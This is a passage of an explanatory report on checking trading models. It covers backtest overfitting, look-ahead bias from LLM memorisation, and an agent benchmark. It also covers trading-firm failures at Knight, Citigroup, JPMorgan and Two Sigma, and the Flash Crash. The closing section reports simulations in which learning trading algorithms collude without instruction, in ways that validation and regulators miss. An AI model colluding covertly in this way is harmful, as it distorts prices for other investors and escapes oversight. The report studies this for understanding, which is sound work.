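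Adding mediocre trials can also lower the threshold that the best result must beat. Gençay proved that adding a trial with an average result usually reduces the variation among the Sharpe ratios faster than it raises the penalty for the number of trials. A long list of nearly identical trials can therefore make the best one look better, even if the researcher reports them all.

When researchers keep a full record of their trials, the threshold can be very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) describes a project with 545 recorded trials and only 139 days of test data. The threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, and none of the project's strategies came close. A researcher who commits to one strategy before seeing any results has a threshold of zero.

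Automated searches make the record more important, because an agent can run a hundred backtests before anyone sees a result. They also make it easier to keep. Gençay built the correction into the search, so the agent could report a strategy only if it beat the current threshold. Of 37 such searches, 36 ended with no acceptable strategy. All 16 searches without the correction reported a strategy, but when Gençay tested the selected strategies on later data, the results were consistent with a true Sharpe ratio of zero.

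Both corrections assume that the backtest's returns are correct. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) warns that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even if it passes every test for overfitting. Leaked future information is a more serious problem. Gençay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7, its deflated Sharpe ratio was a perfect 1.00, and it did even better on the held-out data, because that data contained the same leak.

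### Models that remember the test period

A ratio of 34.7 would make any manager suspicious, but LLMs can leak future information into a backtest in a less obvious way. A model that finished training in late 2023 was trained on articles about which shares rose in 2022 and why. If a researcher asks it to trade through 2022, it may recall the outcome instead of predicting it, even if every document in its prompt dates from before the trade. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

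*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published LLM trading agents before and after the end of their model's training data. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. One test covered the middle two quarters of 2021, and the other covered the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

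Li and colleagues also tested directly whether language models remembered past market data. Three models answered questions about prices and events from January 2022 to June 2023, such as a share's closing price on a given day, and averaged 85% to 93% depending on the type of question. When the researchers altered the news, prices and other data that the agents received, 69% to 82% of their predictions stayed the same.

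The models clearly remembered a lot, but memory may not have caused the whole drop in performance. Xu and colleagues point out that market conditions also change after a cutoff, so a decline alone cannot show that memorisation caused it. Even two periods with the same market return can differ in which shares rose and how steadily. Ordinary overfitting would also produce a decline if the designers had tuned the agents on earlier data. A Sharpe ratio from six months of trading has a standard error of about 1.4, so comparisons between two such periods are imprecise.

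Other studies suggest that the bias depends on the task. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that used models trained only on text published before each test date. A study of one such model, ChronoBERT, found only a modest bias in predicting next-day returns from news. Another model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without the restriction. This implies that at least 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' apparent predictive power was genuine.

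What a model remembers from its training data can even make results worse. Ren and colleagues also describe a study by Glasserman and Lin, who used GPT-3.5 to judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company. Within the period covered by the training data, trading on the model's judgments earned more when the researchers removed the company's name from the headlines, because the model's general knowledge of the company had interfered with its assessment of the news.

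A manager cannot fix the problem by telling the model to ignore its training data. In the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed, such instructions did not stop models from recalling past data, and models could work out hidden names and dates from small clues. Testing on data from after the training cutoff is safer, although the cutoff may be uncertain. One audit found that the knowledge cutoffs of 2026 models were three to six months earlier than their suppliers stated. This gap makes testing on data from after the stated date safer, but it makes comparisons of performance before and after that date less clear.

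### What published studies document

Xu and colleagues examined whether published evidence supports the profits reported for LLM trading agents. They chose 18 studies and assessed each for six threats to validity: the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs, the choice of configuration, and reliance on a single market period. Not every threat applied to every study.

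Four studies met the minimum standard for covering several market periods. For the other five threats, none met the full standard:

| What the study had to document | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available and when trades took place | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What period each model's training data covered | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How and when the researchers chose the assets | 0 | 11 | 3 |
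| Trading costs | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the configuration, and how much repeated runs varied | 0 | 15 | 1 |

None of the studies corrected for the number of trials, and Xu and colleagues found none that calculated the deflated Sharpe ratio or the probability of backtest overfitting. FinMem, which describes one of the best-known agents, chose the agent's risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test. It also repeated its runs and tested for statistical significance, but neither step corrects for choosing a setting in this way.

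These results concern only documentation, and a study that does not report its trading costs may still have found a profitable strategy. Xu and colleagues also picked the studies by hand and refined their criteria as they went, so their counts do not estimate how common each gap is in the field. In the larger survey by Xia and colleagues, 50 of 80 systems were reported to split their data in a way that respected time order, and 48 were reported to have some control for survivorship bias, the distortion from leaving out companies that later failed. These figures are higher partly because Xu and colleagues applied a stricter standard, requiring full documentation for every relevant experiment in a paper.

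There is some evidence of how much a backtest's result can depend on trading costs and the period tested. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, report that FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22% loss when other researchers included trading costs and used a slightly different period. The reported Sharpe ratios for another agent, TradingAgents, were 5.60 to 8.21, but they came from only three months in which the shares it traded were rising. According to Xu and colleagues, a later reproduction with five shares over a year had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

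### A benchmark designed to exclude look-ahead

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) presents a benchmark, rta-bench-1, that addresses many of these problems. It replays three periods in the US stock market: the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. Agents choose among 56 large companies after every fifth trading day. They see only headlines published before that day's close, and their orders go through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs included.

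The exact time of publication matters because companies often release results after the market closes. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 appears to be available at the 16:00 close. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang used the publication times and the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

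Wang ran each period both with real names and with companies and dates disguised, to limit the effect of memory. Wang also replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and confirmed that nothing the agent had seen up to that day changed. This check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, provided the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions.

Wang then separated each agent's return into two parts. One came from exposure to the whole market and to broad styles, such as favouring growth companies. Investors can get this exposure cheaply from an index fund. The remainder, called alpha, could reflect skill in choosing shares. Across 91 runs of six models, no run had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The agents'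 decisions were about as good as picking random companies from the same industries.

Luck also strongly affected single runs. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A manager who compared one run of each model could easily choose the wrong one.

A high score on a memory test does not prove that a backtest is inflated, because a model can remember a period without using that memory to trade. In the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual shares had moved in 2022 without being given any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 would be a perfect ranking). For a period that its training data did not cover, the correlation was only 0.25. Even so, the model forecast no better when it saw the companies'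 real names than when Wang disguised them.

Wang's results are strong evidence against assuming that an LLM agent can pick shares, but they cover only small and mid-sized models that chose among large US companies about once a week. More capable models, or agents with better data, might do better. The benchmark could also miss moderate skill in a single run. The typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an alpha had to be about 14% or higher to be significant. The average over all runs is more precise, and its confidence interval suggests that these models as a group had little or no skill.

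### What live trading can settle

Live trading rules out look-ahead, because neither the researcher nor the model can know the future. With real money, it also shows what trades cost and whether the data arrive on time. A few weeks may be enough to find that trading costs are twice what the backtest assumed. Some public contests in which agents trade on live prices show less about costs, because they simulate the trades and leave out fees. Nobody can rerun a live test, so a model released next year cannot be tested on the same days as this year's models.

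Live results can also suffer from selection bias. If a firm runs 45 strategies live and shows investors only the best one, the formula for the best of 45 backtests applies to the live results too.

The main limitation is the time needed to distinguish a working strategy from a lucky one. Multiplying a strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years tested gives the number of standard errors by which its result should exceed zero. Researchers commonly require about two. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs (2 ÷ 0.5)², or 16, years to reach that threshold. Even then, it has only about an even chance of passing, because its measured ratio is as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. An 80% chance takes about 31 years. Few firms would leave a model unchanged for that long, and the market would change in the meantime.

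Faster strategies need much less time if their Sharpe ratios are high. A market-making program with a true ratio of 5 needs only about two months, because it earns small profits on so many trades that good and bad luck largely cancel out. Live trading can also disprove a claim of a very high ratio sooner than it can confirm a modest one. If a backtest shows a ratio of 3 and the strategy earns nothing above the risk-free rate in its first year of live trading, the result is three standard errors below the backtested ratio.

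A manager has to decide whether to use a slower investment model before the evidence is conclusive. Requiring a mean excess return at least two standard errors above zero screens out most worthless strategies, but also many good ones. After five years of live trading, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would fail that test about four times in five.

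## What happened when trading firms relied on faulty systems?

A good trading strategy can still lose money if the software, data or limits around it are wrong. Official investigations of Knight Capital, Citigroup, JPMorgan and Two Sigma describe such failures in more detail than firms normally publish. Knight's faulty software kept trading after it should have stopped. A Citigroup trader gave a working program the wrong input. JPMorgan used a risk model that understated risk, partly because of a spreadsheet error. US authorities say a Two Sigma employee tampered with models the firm had already approved.

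### Knight Capital: old code on one server

In 2012, Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a trading program for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

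The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still stopped when it should. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.

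Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed. The flag now started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

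Knight had received a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, intended for pre-market trading, triggered them. An engineer who read one would have had up to an hour and a half to investigate why a function abandoned in 2003 was causing errors. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

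The firm's limits did not stop the trading either. A cap on order prices did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the opening. The account that collected unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but SMARS could keep trading after the account exceeded it. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from.

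Staff then made the problem worse. While SMARS was still connected to the market, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, because they distrusted the part of the system that had just changed. Those servers went back to running Power Peg and began to send unwanted orders too. A kill switch would have let staff stop the orders before looking for the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

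The firm had reviewed its controls the year before, when Rule 15c3-5 took effect. Its compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so it did not notice that no control compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in. Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012 without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule.

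The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and its parent company combined with a rival, GETCO, the year after the losses. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup: an amount in the wrong field

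The customers' orders at Knight contained no mistakes, whereas at Citigroup a trader entered the wrong order and the software mostly did what its designers intended. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the Citigroup incident.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup's London-based broker to sell futures on an index of world shares. A trader planned to offset part of the risk by selling a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket worth $444 billion.

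The trader did check the total. A field on the screen was supposed to multiply the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable and the program used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the trader's own entry with a minus sign. Because the trader had expected to see 58 million, the figure looked like confirmation, and the trader carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

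At 8:56, a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. The most relevant warning concerned the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million. Because price data was missing, the warning did not give the total and instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The missing data had also undermined the trader's own check. A final window did show that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

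The hard limits and later controls stopped many of the orders:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked them on the trader's system | 58 | $248 billion |
| The electronic trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| They remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

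Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the whole order at 9:10. A volume-weighted execution algorithm had spread the sale over the rest of the day. The algorithm could not detect that the order was a mistake, but its slow schedule gave the trader time to discover it.

The hard limits let so much through because they applied to each share separately. The intended basket contained 349 orders worth an average of about $166,000, and the limit for each was $2 billion, about 12,000 times as much. In London, Citigroup had no hard limit on the value of the whole basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. By the day of the error, New York's limit was $4 billion, which would have blocked the entire basket.

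Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. This was a plausible response at the time, but nobody reviewed the threshold for the next two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

People were also monitoring the trades in real time. The team that normally monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders had handed that job to another desk at 8:48 because of staff leave. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. When share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team had a system that filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes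 after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the error by looking at a separate risk screen, which tracked actual positions and so was unaffected by the missing index price. At 9:07, the screen should have shown that Citigroup stood to gain from rising shares, with an exposure of just over $1 billion. Instead, it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing quickly.

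An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the sale starting. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). According to Better Regulation, the fines cover failings from April 2018 to May 2022 rather than the typing error alone. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had introduced a hard limit on whole baskets in London, cut the limit for single orders to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

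### JPMorgan: a risk figure that was too low

JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. Its chief investment office held positions so large that other traders nicknamed the London trader behind them the "London Whale". Traders, not an algorithm, chose these trades, but the bank's managers relied on a model to measure the office's risk.

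The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a given period. If a portfolio's one-day VaR is $100 million at the 95% level, the model predicts a loss of more than $100 million on one trading day in 20. Banks set limits on VaR, so a model that underestimates it lets traders take more risk than the bank has agreed to.

In January 2012, the chief investment office exceeded its VaR limit. It had already proposed a new model, which produced a lower figure and brought the office back under the limit. The office therefore had a strong interest in quick approval, and the reviewers worked under pressure. According to the finance magazine CFO, a risk committee approved the model even though the bank never upgraded its computer systems to automate the calculations. Staff ran them on spreadsheets, a process that an internal review group called "error prone".

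People had to copy and paste data from one spreadsheet to another, according to the bank's internal report, cited by Dolfing (2024). Some inputs were out of date, and nobody had properly checked the formulas, according to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*. After the bank published its findings, Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that an error in one formula had lowered VaR.

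Forensic Legibility's *Case 088* explains that the formula divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have divided by their average. Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110, a change of 10. Dividing by the average, 105, gives an increase of about 9.5%, but dividing by the sum, 210, gives about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula always gave half the correct result. The model therefore underestimated the market's volatility by about half.

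Someone with no knowledge of credit derivatives could have found this mistake by working out one row by hand. A bank can also compare VaR with its daily results. At the 95% level, losses should exceed VaR on about one day in a month of 21 trading days. If reported VaR is half what it should be and returns follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed it on about four days. If daily results are independent, an accurate model would produce four or more such days in only about 2% of months. This is faster than testing an investment strategy because a VaR model makes a new prediction every day and the result arrives the next evening.

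Correcting the formula would not have made the model sound. Ina Drew, who ran the chief investment office, described one day's loss as an eight standard deviation event, according to Project Finance International. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large should occur about once in six trillion years. If the bank had underestimated the standard deviation by half, the loss was four standard deviations, which should still occur only about once in 125 years. The more likely explanation is that extreme losses are much more common than a normal distribution implies. JPMorgan's case was therefore a failure of both verification, because the spreadsheet did not calculate what its author intended, and validation, because the method was unsuited to such large positions.

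The VaR errors hid risk, because VaR estimates possible future losses. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* instead says they hid more than $6 billion of actual losses. The spreadsheet did not cost the bank that $6 billion. A correct figure would have kept the office over its limit for longer, but its managers might still have raised the limit or allowed an exception. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, according to CFO, and its chief risk officer was new to the job. Michael Cavanagh, who led the bank's investigation, blamed several failures in risk management, including limits that were not detailed enough, according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. Dolfing puts the regulators' penalties at $1.02 billion, which covered other matters as well as the model.

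### Two Sigma: changes after approval

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses many models to predict securities prices and trades on their combined forecasts. It approved each model before using it, but employees could later change the model's parameters, the numerical settings in its calculations that affect how it behaves. In January 2025, the SEC found that Two Sigma had known for years about weaknesses in how it controlled access to these settings, and had left them unfixed while an employee made unauthorised changes.

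That employee was Jian Wu, who designed forecasting models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had presented the models as sources of new forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them copy those of other Two Sigma models.

A copied forecast can do harm even if it is accurate. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of a stock for each model that predicts its price will rise. If two independent models predict a rise, the firm buys $20 million and has some reason to be more confident. If one model copies the other, the firm still buys $20 million but has only one forecast to justify it. According to the SEC, the changes caused Two Sigma to buy and sell different amounts of securities than its strategies were designed to trade, which cost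 some clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid them.

The changes brought other investors about $450 million in unintended gains, some of which went to funds in which Two Sigma's employees invest, according to the West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). A manager who looked only for models that lost money could therefore have missed the tampering. The firm also paid $90 million in penalties to the SEC.

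The approval process may have had a second weakness. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that an indictment accused Wu of testing models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If so, even a careful reviewer would have approved them based on misleading results. According to the indictment, Two Sigma paid Wu about $23 million for one year because the models appeared so valuable, and Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones when the firm discovered the scheme.

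Prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering on 11 September 2025, and the SEC filed a civil suit the same day. Each criminal charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Wu was a fugitive at the time, and no arrest, trial or judgment appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. The claims about Wu's conduct remain allegations. In December 2023, Wu had begun a defamation case against Two Sigma, claiming to have performed exceptionally well and been paid accordingly. That case ended in 2024.

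### Checks that do not require understanding the model

| | Who relied on what | Fault | Checks in place | Why they failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff relied on the router to stop when an order was complete | Software: old code on one server | Error emails, a position limit and a monitoring screen | Staff did not read the emails, and the limit did not stop orders | Over $460 million in losses and a $12 million penalty |
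| JPMorgan, 2012 | Managers relied on a VaR figure | Model, and the spreadsheet that ran it | Model review and a VaR limit | Reviewers were under pressure, and the limit depended on the faulty figure | About $6 billion in trading losses, only partly due to the model, and $1.02 billion in penalties |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A trader relied on a total shown on a screen | Input: an amount in the wrong field | Warnings, hard limits and two monitoring teams | The trader overrode the warnings, no hard limit covered the basket, and the monitors reacted too late | $48 million in losses and £61.6 million in fines |
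| Two Sigma, 2021–2023 | The firm relied on forecasts from approved models | Tampering with settings (alleged) | Approval before release | Employees could change settings afterwards | $165 million repaid to clients and $90 million in penalties |

People could have caught most of these faults without understanding any model. At Knight, a program could have compared the number of shares customers had ordered with the number SMARS was trading. Citigroup needed a limit on the total value of a basket. Two Sigma could have compared each model's settings with the approved version every night and asked about any difference. It could also have looked for models whose forecasts had become nearly identical. Such a match would have been a reason to ask questions but not proof of tampering, because models that nobody has tampered with sometimes agree closely too.

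These checks compare two figures that should match, so they cannot show whether a model's forecasts are right. At JPMorgan, a hand calculation would have exposed the wrong formula, but judging whether the method suited such large positions required someone who understood both the method and the positions.

It is also easier to identify a missing check after an accident than before it. In a smaller accident in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight because these changes prevented only an exact repetition. In a broader review, Knight could have asked whether any of its systems could send mistaken orders without something stopping them, which would have led reviewers to SMARS.

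### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

These four expensive failures don't show how often trading systems fail. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many systems were running, for how long, and how many faults they had, including those that did little harm, and nobody publishes these figures. The public learns mostly about faults that cost enough, or disturbed the market enough, for a regulator to investigate. Knight's accident of October 2011 appears in the SEC's order only because the much larger one followed. If the Citigroup trader had clicked "Cancel all", the same typing error would have cost nothing and would probably never have become public.

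It is also hard to judge from official orders how well controls work. Regulators punish firms for breaking rules, so nearly every order describes a control that was missing or too weak, while controls that stop a mistake do not lead to an order. Firms also have reasons to settle. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and Citigroup received a 30% discount on the FCA's fine for agreeing to resolve the matter. The orders describe in detail what went wrong, but the firms did not contest them at a trial.

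Public cases will also over-represent faults that a simple comparison could catch and under-represent poor forecasts. Runaway orders cause obvious losses within minutes, and investigators can trace them to a server or a keystroke. An investment model that earns two percentage points a year less than its designers expected breaks no rule, and its results may look like bad luck for decades. A firm can get a less distorted picture of its own systems by recording the mistakes its controls stopped and the small losses that never reached a regulator, but it will still miss the faults that nobody noticed.

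## Can trading models that pass their own firms' checks disrupt a whole market?

The losses at Knight, Citigroup and JPMorgan each involved faults inside one firm. Prices can also collapse when every firm's program works as intended, because each program reacts to prices that the others are moving. To validate a model, a manager tests it on past prices and estimates how far its orders will move the market. Neither step shows how other firms' models will respond, and those firms keep their holdings and trading rules secret.

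### Four funds and one share

Suppose four funds each own a million shares in the same company, bought at €10. Each fund has a program that sells the whole holding once the loss reaches a set limit. A quick sale of a million shares lowers the price by €0.40. Bad news then cuts the price by 5%, to €9.50.

| Fund | Loss limit | Price that triggers a sale | Price when it starts selling | Price after its sale |
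|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | €9.50 | €9.50 | €9.10 |
| B | 8% | €9.20 | €9.10 | €8.70 |
| C | 11% | €8.90 | €8.70 | €8.30 |
| D | 14% | €8.60 | €8.30 | €7.90 |

The news alone lowered the price by 5%, but the price ended up 21% lower. If the news had lowered it by only 4%, no fund would have sold.

Fund D's manager could not have predicted this from D's own model, because a 5% fall is well within D's limit. If fund B's limit had been 10% instead of 8%, B would have kept its shares at €9.10 and the fall would have stopped there. D's program and test results would be the same in either case. D has the loosest limit but gets the worst price, an average of €8.10. If the price later returns to €9.50, selling will have cost D €1.4 million and fund A, which sold first, only €200,000.

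Similar selling happened in the autumn of 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes how AI-related shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and how some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling assets to reduce their borrowing. In South Korea, leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of an index's daily return, had a similar effect. To double the return on €100 million of investors' money, a fund holds €200 million of shares. If the shares fall by 5%, the holding is worth €190 million and the investors' money is worth €90 million. The fund must then sell €10 million of shares in a falling market to bring its holding back to twice the investors' money. The committee found that spillovers to other markets were limited in both cases.

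### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 14:32, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 index futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against a fall. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. When the same investor sold a similar amount earlier that year, it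 combined manual trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time, and the sale took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts. By 14:41 they held as much as they were willing to and began to sell. With few other buyers, they largely traded with each other. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone would have justified selling another 2,400 contracts, about 12 times as many as these firms had added. The algorithm sold faster because volume was high, and its sales gave the other programs more contracts to trade.

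E-mini futures prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too.

At 14:45:28, an automatic control at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices started to rise when trading resumed.

Many individual shares kept falling, partly because of firms' own safety checks. Trading programs commonly pause when prices move too far too fast, since the data may be wrong. This protects the firm, but when many market makers paused at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders then traded at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to be used, some as low as a cent and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. Most prices had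 recovered by about 15:00.

### How much did one program cause?

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on the large sale. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running, and that the algorithm sold more than half of them while the market was rising. The regulators' figures support this last point. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts when prices hit bottom, and prices recovered even as it sold the other 40,000.

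But total volume is a poor measure when so many trades are between fast traders passing contracts to each other. Among other investors, net sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts between 14:32 and 14:45, while net buyers bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm's 35,000, sales and purchases would have been roughly equal. This assumes that everyone else would have traded the same amounts, which is unlikely because many sold in response to the falling price.

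In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined records of individual E-mini trades and found that high-frequency traders had not started the fall or changed their usual pattern of trading as prices dropped. Someone reviewing any one of these firms' programs would probably have found it working normally.

In 2015, US authorities also accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based at his home in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. According to the CFTC, his orders at times made up more than a fifth of all those waiting to sell, but shortly before the steepest part of the fall he switched off the program that placed them. Spoofing may have weakened the market beforehand, but it is harder to see how it could have driven prices down in those last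 few minutes.

The evidence best supports a combination of causes. The large sale probably set off the crash, but an earlier, similar sale by the same investor, spread over five hours, had not caused one. The differences were the algorithm's rule and how other firms' programs responded to its selling on a day when investors were already nervous.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. A reinforcement learning algorithm develops its own strategy by trying actions and keeping those that make money. Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that studying such an algorithm in isolation is not enough, because it learns from a market made up partly of other algorithms.

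Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to see how several of these algorithms would behave together. Learning algorithms played speculators with advance information about an asset's value. The other participants were a market maker, "noise" traders who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to that value, and long-term investors who did not react to information.

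The speculators could make more money by colluding. Suppose two of them know that a share trading at €100 is worth €112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by €1, and both pay the final price for all their shares. If each maximizes its own profit given the other's purchases, each buys 4,000 shares, the price reaches €108 and each makes €16,000. If they collude and buy only 3,000 each, the price stops at €106 and each makes €18,000. The market price is then further from the true value, so other investors learn less from it.

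Each speculator can make more in a single round by cheating. If one buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000, the price is €107.50 and the cheat makes €20,250, which is €2,250 more than under collusion. But the higher price reveals the cheating. If the other speculator responds by buying 4,000 shares in later rounds, the cheat makes at most €16,000 a round, €2,000 less than under collusion, and loses more than its earlier gain within two rounds.

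The algorithms in the simulation learned a strategy of this kind without communicating and without any instruction to collude. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected payoff, Q, from each action in each situation. After every trade, the algorithm updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + discounted value of the best next action)

The learning rate, α, is the weight the algorithm gives to the latest experience. The algorithm first tries many actions at random, then increasingly chooses the one with the highest Q.

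The price strategy worked when there was little noise, because an unusual price then indicated cheating. The algorithms also made collusive profits when there was a lot of noise, but for a different reason. Suppose aggressive trading has a Q of 100 and cautious trading has a Q of 95. With α at 0.1, a single unlucky aggressive trade worth 0 lowers the Q for aggressive trading to 90. The algorithm then chooses cautious trading, and if it has nearly stopped experimenting, it may never learn that aggressive trading was better. When all the algorithms make this mistake, they all earn more. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of noise, neither mechanism produced collusion.

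Both mechanisms made it harder to trade without moving the price, and made prices less informative. A firm's own validation would be unlikely to catch either one, because the code contains no instruction to collude and the profits look like a success. A standard backtest cannot reveal collusion, because past prices do not respond to the algorithm. Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent and would find none here, so Goldstein suggests that the rules may have to change.

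### Exploiting trend-followers

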